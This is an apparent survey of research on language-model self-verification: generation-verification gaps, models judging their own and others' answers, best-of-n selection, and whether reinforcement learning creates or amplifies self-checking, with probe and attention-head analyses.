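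When no one told the models which answers were wrong, their own judgments were again the weak point. They flagged 75.7% of wrong answers as wrong, but also 25.1% of right ones. They became worse at recognising right answers over repeated rounds, although some of that decline is probably a selection effect, since answers a model accepts are not reviewed again. Overall, the method corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of initially right ones. If those rates were the same at every level of accuracy, reviewing would help a model that starts below about 73% accuracy and harm one that starts above it.

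## Do better problem solvers check their own work better?

A model that reviews its work can avoid changing right answers to wrong ones only if it judges them well. We might expect models that are good at solving problems to be good at this too. Researchers can test this without having the model revise its answers. The model answers each problem many times and judges each answer, and the researchers discard those it judged wrong and measure whether the rest are more accurate than the full set.

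### Filtering a model's own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy after filtering} - \text{accuracy before filtering}$$

They also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room there was for it:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

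If filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 73%, the gap is 13 percentage points and the relative gap is 13/40, or 32.5%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each problem and then average the results.

The tests used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, to keep the effects of post-training out of the results. Each model answered every problem 128 times and judged each answer once. In one method, an answer's score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", much like P(True). In another, the model wrote a short justification and a score from 1 to 10. The table shows results from this second method for the Qwen-1.5 family on grade-school word problems, keeping only answers that scored at least 8.

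| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap tended to be larger in larger models. Song and colleagues suggest that, with this method, it rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. They found no such trend in the absolute gap.

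They also conclude that the smallest models can't improve by filtering, but their results include exceptions. When they kept the 30% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct", accuracy rose by 4.6 points for Qwen-2 0.5B and by 2.3 points for Llama 2 7B. The same method was erratic in larger models. For example, keeping the top 20% of answers lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points.

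### How much of the growth is better judgement?

The relative gap can grow even if a model gets no better at judging. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the lenient checker accepted 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The table shows what the same checker would do for solvers of different strength.

| Solver's accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
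| 10% | 16.7% | 6.7 | 7% |
| 30% | 43.5% | 13.5 | 19% |
| 60% | 73.0% | 13.0 | 32% |
| 90% | 94.2% | 4.2 | 42% |

The checker is equally good in every row. If nine in ten answers are wrong, most of the remaining answers are still wrong after the checker discards half of the wrong ones. If only one in ten is wrong, the same filter cuts the error rate nearly in half. The absolute gap rises and then falls as the solver improves, because a weak solver produces few right answers to keep and a strong solver produces few wrong answers to discard.

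Part, but probably not all, of the trend in the relative gap therefore comes from larger models solving more problems. For a checker as weak as these models, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 75% would increase the relative gap by about half, but the gap more than doubled between the models with 4 and 72 billion parameters.

Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. When they varied one model at a time, the gap grew with the size of the checker. It shrank with the size of the solver, probably because larger solvers' mistakes were harder to spot. A larger model is therefore a better judge, but its own answers are also harder to judge.

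The gains depended heavily on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one point and often lowered it slightly. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check by following the rules, only a few of the largest models improved. Qwen-2 72B rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, while Llama 3 70B did not improve at all. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains many examples of mathematics being checked but few of sudoku being checked. That would fit the view that self-checking depends on such examples, but they did not search the text for them.

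### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues use a similar measure, verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

A checker can also raise verifier gain by recognising hard questions, but this does not raise Song's gap. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each and is always right on the first and always wrong on the second. Its checker accepts all ten right answers and one wrong one. Of the 11 accepted answers, 91% are right, compared with 50% before filtering, so the verifier gain is 41 points. But filtering has not improved accuracy on either question, so Song's gap is zero. This may be why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions, although Kadavath and colleagues had found P(True) useful on trivia. A model may be able to predict which questions it will probably get wrong without being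 able to pick out a better answer to any of them.

For the same reason, verifier gain can overstate how much a model would improve by answering again until the checker accepts. It is exact only if all the questions are equally hard. Lu and colleagues tried this procedure with 144 pairs of solver and checker. Verifier gain predicted which pairs would improve most, and its predictions were better with ten attempts than with three.

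Their full study covered 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks, ranging from logic puzzles and matrix multiplication to competition mathematics and exam questions. In the main comparison, each of the 21 post-trained models judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

Better solvers gave more correct verdicts overall. But if 90% of a model's answers are right, it can get 90% of its verdicts on them right by accepting every answer, which produces no gain. The share of wrong answers that a checker accepts is a more informative measure. Better solvers accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and of those from models in their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Self-checking produced the smallest gains, and better solvers gained no more from it than weaker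 ones.

Similarly, post-training raised Qwen3's accuracy at solving problems by an average of 35.4% but made the models more likely to accept their own mistakes. They did become much better at checking answers from other model families. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* likewise reports that training a model to produce answers does not improve its self-checking to the same degree.

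The comparison between families has a weakness. When a strong model checks answers from other families, many come from weaker solvers, which make more mistakes and more obvious ones. The strong model could therefore seem better at judging other families' answers than its own, even if it had no particular trouble detecting its own errors. But the similarity of the answers also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues represented each solution's content as a vector and compared the solver's vectors with the checker's. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the checker accepted.

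### Has the checking moved?

Song's relative gap grew with model size, but Lu's better solvers gained no more from checking their own work than weaker solvers did. These results conflict partly because the measures differ. Lu's verifier gain is an absolute difference, and Song's absolute gap did not grow with model size either.

The two studies also tested different models. Song and colleagues tested base models from 2024 and earlier. When they repeated part of the study on post-trained versions, the trend held for Llama 2 but not for Qwen-1.5 or Qwen2.5. Lu's strongest solvers were newer models trained to reason at length. These often write phrases such as "let me check" before giving an answer, whereas the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families, which gained more from a separate check, rarely do. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model that has already checked its work has little to gain from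 checking it again. If so, a small gain would mean that the model had checked its work while solving the problem, not that it was unable to check.

In one of Song's experiments, the researchers trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had judged correct, then repeated the process with the new models. Accuracy rose, and the gap all but disappeared within two or three rounds, as further filtering added almost nothing. But the models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts, probably because they had settled on wrong answers that they kept judging correct. This loss did not occur when the researchers used an answer key instead of the models' judgements. A gap of zero can therefore mean that training has removed the mistakes a model can detect, or that it has reinforced mistakes the model can't detect.

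The evidence that checking has moved is a correlation across four model families, which differ in much more than how often they write "wait". Phrases like this also don't prove that a model is checking anything.

A better test would use one model that can answer with or without long reasoning, such as Qwen3. The model would solve the same problems both ways, then judge both sets of answers with no limit on reasoning. If the model now does its checking during long reasoning, the separate check should remove a much larger share of the errors from the short solutions than from the long ones. If it removes few from either, the model is failing to detect its own mistakes both while solving and afterwards. Short solutions probably contain mistakes that are easier to detect, so a second model should also judge both sets to show how much of the difference comes from this. Researchers could also delete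 only the checking passages from the long solutions and let the model continue without them, to separate the effect of checking from that of longer reasoning.

### Choosing one answer out of eight

A model can also use its judgement to choose the best of several attempts. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested this on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct answer on only 41.9%.

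In terms of problems, GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer available on 47 and chose one on 36. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of its "headroom". *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) defines a measure of this kind:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the chosen answer} - \text{accuracy of one attempt}}{\text{chance that any attempt is right} - \text{accuracy of one attempt}}$$

By this definition, a single attempt would have been right on about 30 of the problems (35%), so choosing among attempts gained about six problems out of a possible 17. The model could sometimes recognise its right answers, but it missed most of the possible gain from its extra attempts.

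Gemini-3.5-flash did somewhat better, recovering 43% of its headroom. Jain concludes that the gap widens as models get better at solving problems, because the stronger of the two solvers lost more percentage points by choosing badly. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and a solver that finds more right answers can lose more points by choosing badly.

The test of outside checkers avoids the weakness in Lu's comparison, because every checker chose from the same solver's answers. A stronger model from another family chose correctly 3.5 percentage points more often than the solver did, and a weaker one 2.3 points less often. This suggests that an outside checker's ability matters as well as its independence, but the differences are only three more and two fewer correct choices on 86 problems, and could easily be chance.

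### Mistakes that a model repeats

A model can catch many of its random slips by solving the problem again, since the second attempt will rarely contain the same slip. But if a mistake comes from a false belief or a method the model always misapplies, the second attempt will probably repeat it, and the model will then accept the wrong answer even if it has no preference for its own writing.

Majority voting has the same weakness, and Jain found that it did not solve the problem of choosing among a model's answers. As a model makes more attempts, the vote settles on its most common answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that voting can therefore solve only the problems where that answer is right. On the others, more attempts make a wrong answer more likely to win.

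*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors. It was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for models in the same family, and 0.47 for models from different families. Liu then had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared three ways of choosing one. In the first, the model scored its own solutions. In the second, the most common answer among the 12 was chosen. In the third, Qwen3-235B and three models from other developers each solved the problem once without seeing the solutions, and their most common answer determined the choice. The table gives the percentage of problems where the chosen answer was right.

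| Benchmark (number of problems) | Scored by the solver | Solver's most common answer | Panel of four models | Right answer among the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 30.0 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench, mathematics (674) | 62.2 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 26.3 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge (1,000) | 43.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

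Self-scoring did worse than a simple vote on three of the four benchmarks and about the same on the fourth. The panel did best on all four, but this may be because the other models were better solvers than Qwen3-235B. Liu therefore also compared panels of different models with repeated attempts by one model, matched for size and average accuracy. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels still led by 12.5 to 16.7 points, a difference of only four or five problems.

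Different models also share some mistakes. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 3.0% of the GPQA questions. Some of these GPQA errors came from a convention that every model applied, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on AIME, presumably because its answers are whole numbers and so many wrong ones are possible.

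The clearest evidence that models have particular trouble catching their own mistakes comes from small vision models. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows an abnormality. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for differences in how readily checkers accept answers and how convincing solvers' mistakes are, the two factors that complicate Lu's comparison.

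Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. Self-preference, which Panickssery and colleagues found in summaries, could contribute, but repeated mistakes explain much of the effect. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. A checker that solved the problem again and compared the results would miss those errors.

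Jin and colleagues got better results by changing the question. When a model had accepted an answer but given a different one on a second attempt, it identified a visible feature that would distinguish the two, then looked for that feature in the image without being told either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. Whether that helps overall depends on how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

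### Newer models as judges of proofs

The same questions arise for the much stronger models of 2026, which researchers increasingly test on written proofs. A proof can contain a fatal gap even if its conclusion is correct. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write proofs for university mathematics problems and judge 888 expert-marked proofs by various models. The table shows seven of the 11 models tested, with their scores on undergraduate problems and their verdicts. The last column gives the verifier gain each model would have if half of the proofs were valid.

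| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Verifier gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 26.7% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 29.4% | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 66.9% | 35.0% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 82.5% | 33.1% | 21 |
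| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 61.3% | 11 |

The best prover was also the best judge, but the two rankings were otherwise largely different. Claude Opus 4.8 proved nearly three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but was no better at judging proofs. The proofs were unusually hard to judge because Kong and colleagues had selected ones that another model judged inconsistently across repeated attempts. The models would probably accept fewer invalid proofs in an ordinary sample. Most of the proofs came from other models, so the results show how well models judge proofs in general rather than their own specifically.

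A model may find it easier to judge a proof when it has a correct one to compare it with. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) sets models 300 theorem-proving tasks from research papers in theoretical computer science. A cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, marks each new proof with the published one to hand, and the benchmark accepts the new proof if at least three of four verdicts are favourable. On 100 proofs that experts had marked, more than 90% of these decisions were correct. A model that checks its own work on a new problem has no published proof to compare it with.

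### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

In most of these experiments, a model judges one answer at a time, which may understate what it can do. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models write 16 solutions to each problem and choose one, either by scoring each solution separately from 1 to 10 or by comparing them in pairs. On a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, chose a correct program 66.1% of the time when it scored solutions separately and 73.3% when it compared them. Comparing still did better when both methods used the same number of calls to the model.

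Scoring solutions separately often failed because the models gave nearly all of them top marks. On one problem, Qwen3-4B gave a score of 10 out of 10 to 12 of its 16 solutions, although only four were correct. When it compared two programs side by side, it identified the one that used a much faster method and would finish within the time limit. A model may therefore be able to rank its answers even if it scores them too generously to reject any. Lu's accept-or-reject verdicts could not measure this ability.

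The gains were largest on hard problems. On the hardest problems in another programming test, a single attempt by GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 40.2% of the time, and choosing among attempts by comparing them raised this to 63.9%. Reasoning models can therefore still benefit from a separate check, which counts against the idea that all of their useful checking now happens while they solve the problem.

Comparing answers was less reliable in the older base models. Song and colleagues also ran knockout tournaments between answers to the word problems. The tournaments raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 72B by 6.4 points, more than twice as much as scoring each answer separately did, but slightly lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

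Later work suggests that comparing solutions also has an advantage in newer models. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) had the same model write eight solutions and compare them on several aspects. This was the best way to choose a solution on harder tests, including expert-level questions and chess problems. On AIME, where the models were already accurate, a simple majority vote did about as well.

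## Does rewarding correct answers produce real self-checking?

Models trained to reason at length often check their work while solving a problem. Many learned to do this through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers but gives no separate reward for checking. They are therefore a good test of whether training can produce a skill it does not target. If a model trained this way begins to write "wait, let me check" and catches mistakes by doing so, it has learned to check only because checking leads to right answers.

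The best-known claim that rewarding correct answers produces real self-checking comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3, without first training it on example solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the response followed a required layout. During training, the responses got longer, the scores rose, and the model began to reconsider what it had already written, often after a word like "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

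Nature Asia reports that R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics test. R1, a sister model that also learned from example solutions, scored 79.8%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, repeats the claim that self-verification and reflection "emerge organically without explicit instruction". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's team described the model in less human terms after comments from peer reviewers.

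The claim has two parts: that reinforcement learning created the habit of checking, and that the checks are useful.

### How a reward for answers reaches the checks

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

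Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, if we ignore the reward for layout. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these values.

Training therefore reinforces a "wait" that led the model to fix an error as much as a "wait" that changed nothing, if both appear in correct attempts. If a habit is uncorrelated with success, training strengthens it on some attempts and weakens it on others, and over many problems these changes roughly cancel out. But a habit can grow without causing any success, as long as the attempts that contain it are correct more often than the others.

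### Checking before reinforcement learning

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, a paper from Essential AI, tested DeepSeek's claim about where reflection comes from. It used snapshots of OLMo-2 that had not undergone any reinforcement learning. After the cue "Wait," snapshots from later in pretraining recovered from more planted errors than earlier ones did.

The researchers also gave each snapshot its own failed solutions. In one, a 32-billion-parameter snapshot had to find an input that would make a short program print two particular words. The program swaps two words, but the model gave the desired output as the input. After "Wait," it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and swapped the words.

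Testing 40 snapshots on six sets of questions gave 240 combinations. The snapshots recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of them and from at least one of their own errors in 154. One success is easy to reach when most sets contained dozens or hundreds of questions. But the test on the models' own errors was also unusually hard, because it used only questions that every snapshot of the same size had got wrong. The main measure counted any right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned a mistake, so in some of the successes the model may just have solved the question from scratch.

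Without a cue, checking is much rarer. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, reconsidered its work in about 0.6% of its outputs on 500 mathematics problems, or about three outputs if it answered each problem once. In the example they print, the model reconsiders a relationship between two sequences and then answers 2 instead of 504.

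Zhu and colleagues then took reasoning from a version of the same model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. They cut this reasoning off just before the fine-tuned model wrote "wait" and let the base model continue. The base model now reflected in 18.6% of cases. They conclude that it has a hidden capacity for reflection. It may instead have been imitating a style. R1's solutions read like someone thinking aloud ("Okay, so I need to..."), and "wait" would be a likely next word in such a passage whether or not the reasoning contained a mistake.

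They also found a direction in the models' activations that separates moments just before a model writes "wait" from similar moments when it doesn't. Strengthening this direction raised accuracy by up to 12% on some tests, and weakening it shortened the outputs by more than 32% with little loss of accuracy. The direction affects how much the model reconsiders, but this doesn't show that it does so at the right moments.

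### Why one model improved and another did not

If reinforcement learning builds on existing habits, a model that already checks its work should gain more from the training. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers gave two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

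Before training, Qwen already checked results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama. Qwen did both more often as its score rose, while Llama did little of either throughout. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the right one, so a count of checking phrases would have missed this silent checking.

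The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed Llama's behavior directly. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used checking, backtracking and other strategies. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions ended in wrong answers, so it had not simply learned how to solve the puzzles. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on meaningless filler of the same length, left its accuracy at about 30–35%. After fine-tuning on all the strategies, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened two others, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

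Llama also caught up with Qwen when the researchers continued its pretraining on mathematical web text selected to contain more of these behaviours. This is the best evidence that a base model's existing behaviours determine what it can learn through reinforcement learning. But it comes from two small models and one game, in which checking a result only requires comparing it with the target.

### Amplification or creation?

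These results favour the view that reinforcement learning amplifies checking over the view that it creates it. A simplified version of the training shows how strong amplification can be. Suppose that in each round the model attempts many problems and then learns to imitate its right attempts. If s is the share of attempts that contain a check, the share in the next round, s′, satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{success rate with a check}}{\text{success rate without one}}$$

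If attempts with a check succeed twice as often as those without, a checking habit that starts in 0.6% of attempts reaches 16% after five rounds and 86% after ten. Someone who looked only at the start and the end would think the habit was new. A habit that starts at exactly zero never appears, because there is nothing to reward.

This amplification makes checks more common without making any single check more accurate. Reinforcement learning could also make each check more accurate, which would be a way of creating an ability even if the base model already produced the word "wait". The evidence on base models can't rule this out for R1-Zero, which is far larger than the models tested. It does show that the appearance of "wait" during training is poor evidence of a new ability.

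### Do the checks change the answer?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics tests. Another language model marked every point where a solution reached a possible answer, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. Kang and colleagues count everything after the first answer as reflection.

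More than 90% of the reflections kept a right answer or repeated a wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence against real self-checking than it seems. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 85 of 100 problems, and it checks every answer three times. Even if it checked perfectly and fixed all 15 errors on the first check, it would confirm the existing answer in 285 of 300 checks, or 95%. The share of wrong first answers that the model later fixes is more informative.

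Kang and colleagues provide a way to estimate it. They trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached its first answer, and compared the model's accuracy at that point with its accuracy when it wrote full solutions. The last column of the table gives the net share of errors that continuing removed.

| Test | Accuracy, stopped at first answer | Accuracy, full solution | Errors removed |
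|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| MATH500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

The detector sometimes stops too early, which exaggerates these shares. Even so, the checks after the first answer seem to help somewhat, though they use many tokens and help least where the model makes the most mistakes.

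The more serious evidence against the checks comes from Kang and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning made two models better at solving problems but barely changed how much they gained from reflection. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers became 7.7 percentage points more accurate, while the gain from reflection grew by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

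Fine-tuning on examples of reflection had a similar effect. The researchers made six training sets by cutting long solutions off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two models on each set with the same total number of tokens. Training on solutions with six answers instead of one raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers.

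They also varied the share of training solutions in which reflection had corrected a mistake, from none to all. Raising this share did not increase the chance that a model followed a wrong answer with a right one, which stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

But Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection leaves out any check before the first answer. If a model writes "wait, that sign is wrong" halfway through a calculation and then reaches the right result, they credit that result to the first try. Reinforcement learning could have improved this kind of checking a great deal without affecting their measure.

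### Changing course halfway

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of approach anywhere in a solution. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle where the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. They tested 20 snapshots from each training run and had GPT-4o identify solutions where the model switched approaches. They also trained two larger models on mathematics.

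Across all three tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of solutions where it changed approach and 16.44% of those where it didn't. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, so the results for each task are more useful.

| Model and task | Solutions with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
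| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

In mathematics, every model was much less accurate when it changed approach during a solution. The two researchers call such changes harmful, but a model probably changes approach more often when a solution is already going wrong. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem and adjusted for temperature, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to 8. Even the smaller gap doesn't show that changing approach caused the errors, because some attempts at the same problem still go worse than others. To test that, researchers would have to remove the change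 from a solution and let the model continue without it.

The study is stronger evidence against sudden insight. Changes of course did not become more helpful as training went on. The researchers counted an "aha moment" only when a model that had kept failing a problem, and had rarely changed course on it, began to do better in the attempts where it did change course. These moments were extremely rare. However, the training had modest effects, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics score from 31% to 35%, so it may not have reached the stage that DeepSeek described.

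Prompting the model to reconsider helped more than the changes in approach it made unprompted. When the researchers queried Qwen2.5-1.5B again with an added cue to reconsider, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 23% of its wrong answers but also changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started above 50% accuracy would have got worse.

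### A check that depends on three attention heads

Written checks do matter in at least one model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown using the same recipe as R1-Zero. The model learned to list one attempt after another and label each. For example, given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it wrote "(not 28)" after four failed combinations and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. Because the labels always came in the same place, the researchers could study what happened inside the model just before each one.

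Lee and colleagues suspected that the model compared each result with the target in the prompt. Attention heads are the parts of the model that bring in information from earlier tokens. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had just reached it. When the researchers switched off these heads in 300 cases where the model had originally found and recognised a correct solution, it almost always failed to recognise the solution and kept searching.

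Later in the network, the researchers found components that promote words such as "success" and "correctly", and others that promote words such as "failed". The heads activate the "success" components when a result matches the target. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly they did this and found that turning off three of them was enough to disable the check. Other ranking methods produced different small groups, so these three are not the whole mechanism.

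The base model had similar parts. It could also play the game when given five examples of the format, and switching off the 33 heads disrupted its checks too. Switching off only the three heads had a weaker effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. This fits amplification, but it also means training changed how the check works, not just how often the model writes one.

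A larger model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions was harder to disrupt. With many heads switched off, it often labelled a right solution as wrong but then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself, so it probably had more than one way to check. In all these tests, unlike in most problems, the prompt included the target, so the model only had to compare two numbers.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

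Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a signal of correctness on problems without a printed answer. They split long solutions into sections at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each section and mark it right or wrong. Then they trained probes, much like those for true and false statements, to predict the mark from the model's activations at the end of the section. They tested QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and five models trained on R1's solutions.

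Probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.82 on grade-school word problems, 0.84 on harder mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes on the largest Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. The probes were fairly well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on. They transferred well between the word problems and the harder mathematics, but a probe trained on word problems had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely better than chance. Much of the signal was present before the model had written the answer, and it got stronger as the answer approached.

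An ordinary post-trained Llama model of the same size had a much weaker signal. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training on long reasoning strengthens self-verification, but part of the difference could come from the text itself. By its fourth check, a reasoning model has often reached the same answer three times, and a probe could use that agreement to predict that the answer is right.

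The signal was good enough to shorten the model's reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy. On the harder mathematics problems, the researchers stopped the Llama reasoning model once the probe's estimate of the chance that its current answer was right reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 85%, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full solutions. With a threshold of 90%, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. When the researchers instead stopped the model after a fixed number of answers, its accuracy was about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for a probe threshold that used a similar number of tokens.

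### A good signal and idle checks

These models often kept checking after their own activations indicated that the answer was right. The reward gives them little reason to stop, because a right answer gets the same reward however many times the model checks it, and an extra check occasionally catches an error. When the reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, the best policy is to keep checking as long as another check might help and is unlikely to spoil the answer. The same reasoning could explain why Kang's models reflected so much on easy problems, where they reached an answer early and had plenty of room left.

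Knowing that an answer is wrong also doesn't supply the right one. A model may detect an error, try again with the same method and make the same mistake. In Kang's count this is an idle check, even if the model was right to doubt its answer. In Countdown, the model can always try another combination, so reliably recognizing that a result is "not 28" can help it find the answer.

Finally, the probe and the written check are separate outputs of the same network. Researchers train the probe on hundreds of labelled problems only to detect correctness, while the model's next word depends on many other things, including how solutions in its training data usually continue. Models that learned from R1's solutions may write "wait" partly because R1 did. This could also explain why Lu and colleagues found such phrases in nearly all outputs from some model families and almost none from others.

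### Learning to check from traces of reasoning

Two studies from 2026 trained small transformers from scratch to see what kind of checking they learn from written reasoning. Both used next-token prediction with no reward for correct answers.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) used short calculations such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where the numbers wrap around at 97 (so −1 becomes 96). They replaced some of the numbers in the problem and the middle step with random ones, but left the final answer correct. The problem and the middle step could then disagree, but the model still had to predict the answer.

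When 1% of the problems and 10% of the middle steps contained errors, the model went through three stages. At first it calculated the answer from the middle step. Later, when the problem and the step disagreed, it spread its probability over many numbers. Finally, it ignored the middle step and calculated the answer from the problem. That is the better strategy here because, when the two disagree, the error is about 11 times as likely to be in the step as in the problem. When errors were equally common in both places, the model stayed in the second stage.

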